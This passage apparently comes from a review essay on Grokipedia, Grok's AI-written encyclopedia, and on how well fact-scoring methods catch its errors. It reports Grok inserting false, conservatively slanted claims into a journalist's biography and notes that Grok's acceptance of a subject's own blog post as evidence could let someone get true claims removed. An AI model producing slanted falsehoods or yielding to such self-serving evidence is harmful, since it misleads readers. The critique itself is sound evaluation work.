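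*Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (Savage, 2026) reports that the main facts in New York Times reporter Charlie Savage's biography were accurate, but that Grok had added false claims with a conservative slant. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes how Grok agreed to delete one of these claims, which could be true only if Savage had written about a plea agreement before it existed. Grok accepted a Justice Department press release and Savage's own blog post as evidence. The correction was right, but if Grok accepts people's blog posts about themselves as evidence, someone could get a true claim removed the same way.

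Orban's *How Do Wikipedia And Grokipedia Compare?* is the most favourable to Grokipedia, which won on all seven topics with an average quality score of 94% against Wikipedia's 76%. Both encyclopedias got 5.0 out of 5 for accuracy on every topic, and Orban concludes from this that hallucination is no longer a concern in this kind of content. Seven topics are too few to support that conclusion. Because every article got full marks, the scores also can't show which encyclopedia is more accurate. Errors like those in Adair's biography are easy to miss without close knowledge of the subject.

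### Repetition, emphasis and old facts

Several of these readers complained about things that aren't false. The article on Adair explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and gives his academic title four times. The one on Sanger summarises his dissertation three times and has two sections on his conversion to Christianity. Sanger estimates that without the repetition, his Grokipedia article would be shorter than Wikipedia's article on him, which has 5,592 words. Jiang and colleagues found with deliberately repetitive biographies that repetition can raise the share of claims rated as supported.

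Poor emphasis does not affect the share of claims counted as supported if the facts are right. For example, 404 Media's *Grokipedia is the antithesis of everything that makes Wikipedia good* points out that Grokipedia's list of notable people from Baltimore began with recent mayors in no clear order. A claim-by-claim check would still mark each mayor's entry as correct.

Splitting an article into claims can also hide a false connection between true facts. Sanger's father was a seabird biologist, and Sanger became an agnostic, but he objects to the article's suggestion that his father's work led to his agnosticism. If a program extracts the two facts without the link, it will mark both as true. D-FActScore shares this weakness, which Chiang and Lee illustrate with the deliberately absurd claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

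Outdated facts are harder to catch because a source may still support them. Harrison's *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia* gives the example of Steven Pruitt, who has made more edits to English Wikipedia than anyone else. Grokipedia listed him as working for a company he had left more than a year earlier. His LinkedIn profile, which he hadn't updated, still named the company. A judge given that profile as evidence would mark the claim as supported. Only someone who knew about the job change or found a newer source would catch the error.

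A factual score can also miss political slant. Sanger had ChatGPT rate the introductions of articles on 11 disputed topics from 1 (most neutral) to 5 (most biased). Wikipedia averaged 3.5 and Grokipedia 2.1. He cautions that this was not a scientific study, and he had originally chosen the topics to illustrate Wikipedia's bias. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 US politicians and found that Grokipedia's read further left than Wikipedia's for the most liberal politicians and further right for the most conservative.
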